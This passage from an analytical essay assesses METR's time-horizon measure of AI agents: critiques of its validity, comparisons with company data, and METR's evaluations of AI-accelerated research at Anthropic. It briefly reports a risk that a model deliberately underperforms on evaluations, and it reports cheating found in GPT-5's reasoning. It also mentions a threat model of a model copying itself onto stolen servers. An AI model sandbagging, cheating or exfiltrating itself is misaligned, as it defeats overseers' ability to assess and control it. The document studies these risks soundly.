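In early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The model had reached half the median forecast with ten months of the year left. Starting from 12 hours in February, even the old doubling time of 207 days would give about 35 hours by the end of December. But the lower limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, about the same as the estimate for its predecessor, so the jump could have been far smaller than it looked.

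By November, the highest horizon METR reported for public models was 27 hours, close to the January median. But METR had measured it on a different task suite, TH2, so the result doesn't show that the first forecast was right and the revision an overreaction. Cotra's forecast was about TH1.1, which stopped giving reliable measurements at 16 hours, just above the forecast's 20th percentile. Nobody knows what a model with a 27-hour horizon on TH2 would have scored on a version of TH1.1 with enough long tasks.

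## What the measure says about real work and particular dangers

METR's 27-hour horizon describes performance on METR's own tasks. Its usefulness to an employer depends on *external validity*, the degree to which the results hold for other work. Kwa and colleagues tested this in the original paper, and their results support the trend in horizons over time better than the specific lengths in hours.

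### METR's own checks

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of programming problems from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. Horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. This is a weak test of whether the trend holds for real work, though, because SWE-bench Verified includes only well-specified problems whose solutions a computer can check.

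The 70 days may also be too short. The benchmark's time estimates are for maintainers, who know the code, and may understate how long an outsider would need on the easier problems. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep.

Another check used 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of hard real-world work that METR's tasks often lack. Examples include novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR used only tasks that a program could score, so the result may not hold for work that only a person can judge.

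Kwa and colleagues also examined failed attempts. In 12 of its 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

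The most realistic check used a small set of problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix them. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. On work like this, a two-hour horizon might correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

Automatic scoring can also miss faults that make work unusable. In an August 2025 follow-up study, METR compared it with holistic scoring, which is based on the quality of the whole result, and reported that agents performed substantially worse under the holistic method. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised or undocumented, so an agent that succeeds on a task in METR's suite may have done only part of the job.

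### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin's article *Against the METR graph*, which appeared in the AI publication Transformer, argued that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. METR did not comment before publication, but its paper and other analyses address most of the arguments.

Witkin's first objection was about realism. No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thought this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. But success rates also depend on how long the tasks are, and the 30% figure covers only models from early 2025 and before. Witkin didn't mention that performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which matters more for the trend.

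Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks for ten more. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that leaving out public tasks lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than half, which partly addresses the concern. But METR left out far fewer tasks than Witkin flagged.

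Witkin also objected that the people METR timed were unrepresentative. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful timings per task. METR acknowledges that most of these people attended leading universities, and I don't think it has a good answer to the objection.

Witkin's complaint that paying baseliners by the hour rewarded slow work is weaker, because METR also gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time. On a task that averaged four hours, wasting an hour would earn one extra hour's pay, while being fastest would earn a bonus of four hours' pay. With three people competing, anyone with an average chance of winning would expect to lose money by slowing down. A fast worker might also be able to start another paid task.

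Witkin's best evidence is METR's finding about maintainers. If a task takes a baseliner five hours and an expert one hour, a five-hour horizon overstates how well the agent could replace the expert. METR concedes this, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Witkin is right that METR's early publicity, which described tasks that take "humans" days or weeks, made this easy to miss.

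Witkin disagreed with a common reply from the chart's defenders, that such errors affect every task equally and leave the trend unchanged, because expertise might shorten long tasks much more than short ones. If experts could do the tasks at o3's 110-minute horizon in 11 minutes, while GPT-2's two-second tasks still took two seconds, the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 290. Growth would be considerably slower but still fast.

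The SWE-bench result is also some evidence against Witkin's prediction. Its task times are estimates of how long experts would take, and they gave a shorter doubling time than METR's tasks did.

Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out error in the human times, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis estimated the effect of that error, which Witkin said nobody could do. But such a calculation can't correct for a biased sample. I think Witkin's arguments are good reasons to distrust the figures in hours, but not to ignore the trend.

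### Task lengths inside AI companies

Data from AI companies' own work could settle some of this dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap was even larger for the best models available on 1 September 2026. Naam put their METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies estimates of about 12 minutes from OpenAI and nine minutes from Google.

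But Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement. The conversion probably overstates the horizon. METR's best 50% horizon for public models in November was 27 hours, and 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter. At that ratio, the 80% horizon would be 4.5 to seven hours, or roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

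If the companies' figures refer to staff who already know the project, that would explain much of the remaining gap, because METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person, while employees may give an agent jobs that nobody could finish.

Naam's finding about growth is potentially more damaging because it casts doubt on METR's trend, which METR could still defend after conceding that its hours don't transfer to ordinary work. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, four months is only about one doubling at METR's latest pace, and the data come from one company.

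Workers' reports suggest smaller gains than the chart might lead people to expect. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median reported change in the value of their work from AI tools was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR thought there were reasons to doubt even that. These figures are consistent with rapid growth in horizons, because an agent can get much better at one part of a job while the rest still takes a person just as long.

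### From a general score to a particular danger

A general score can be useful for safety even if it converts poorly into hours of office work. A model is unlikely to pose a threat that requires abilities well above its measured level, even if nobody has built a test for that threat. METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied on this reasoning.

With GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and a slope of 0.6, an agent would complete about 8% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. A threat that required many successes of that kind in a row would therefore be very unlikely. The argument is weaker if one success is enough and the agent can easily try many different approaches.

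The inference also assumes that the threat requires the abilities METR measured rather than others, such as persuasion. A threat model is needed to defend this assumption.

The measured score must also be close to the model's best, but a model could deliberately underperform, or METR could fail to draw out its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, so even this general test depended partly on information from the developer.

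The safety margin has to last until the next test. If a threat requires a time horizon ten times longer than the current one, models would reach it in about a year at METR's latest estimate of the growth rate. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Testing for automated AI research

By June 2026, METR's hardest tasks no longer provided the upper limit that this inference depends on. METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tests alone. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported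 that reading. Mythos 5 had also misread some nuanced instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

METR's later evaluations focused more on AI research and used more evidence from the model's developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with its own tests. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another, called Sunlight, the agent had to do open-ended research and write a report.

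In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined the threat directly, asking whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR ran five tasks over ten business days. Relying mainly on the Speedrun and information from Anthropic, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

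However, company evidence can be poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

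METR criticised the small sample and coarse questions in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before AI could fully automate it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

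According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

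The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This estimate matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold for accelerated research. The threshold requires that progress reach twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed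 that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public estimates are consistent with that caution, since 1.9 is just below the required doubling and the interval extends well to either side of it.

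### A partial return to threat-specific testing

METR has partly returned to testing for specific threats. It now chooses many of its tasks and questions because they bear on automated AI research. Kinniment and colleagues presented the results from TH2, the new general suite, as evidence about the acceleration of AI research. The change began before the old suite saturated. By the time of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had already combined its work on autonomy and automated AI research into one programme.

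But METR's current approach differs from its 2023 method, which inferred danger from artificial tasks. AI companies already use their models for research, so METR can look for acceleration in that research directly. General measures remain important because the main public evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is a broad benchmark index.

Direct observation also has drawbacks. It detects acceleration only after it has begun, and it requires the company's cooperation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders must therefore take much of METR's judgement on trust.

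The focus on AI research is defensible, because a model that can improve itself could make every other danger arrive sooner. But data on Anthropic's research speed can't show whether a model could copy itself onto stolen servers and keep running there. Barnes's 2024 reassurance was about models that couldn't do a day's human work, and it no longer applies now that public models reach 27 hours on METR's tasks. Threats other than automated research therefore need separate arguments.
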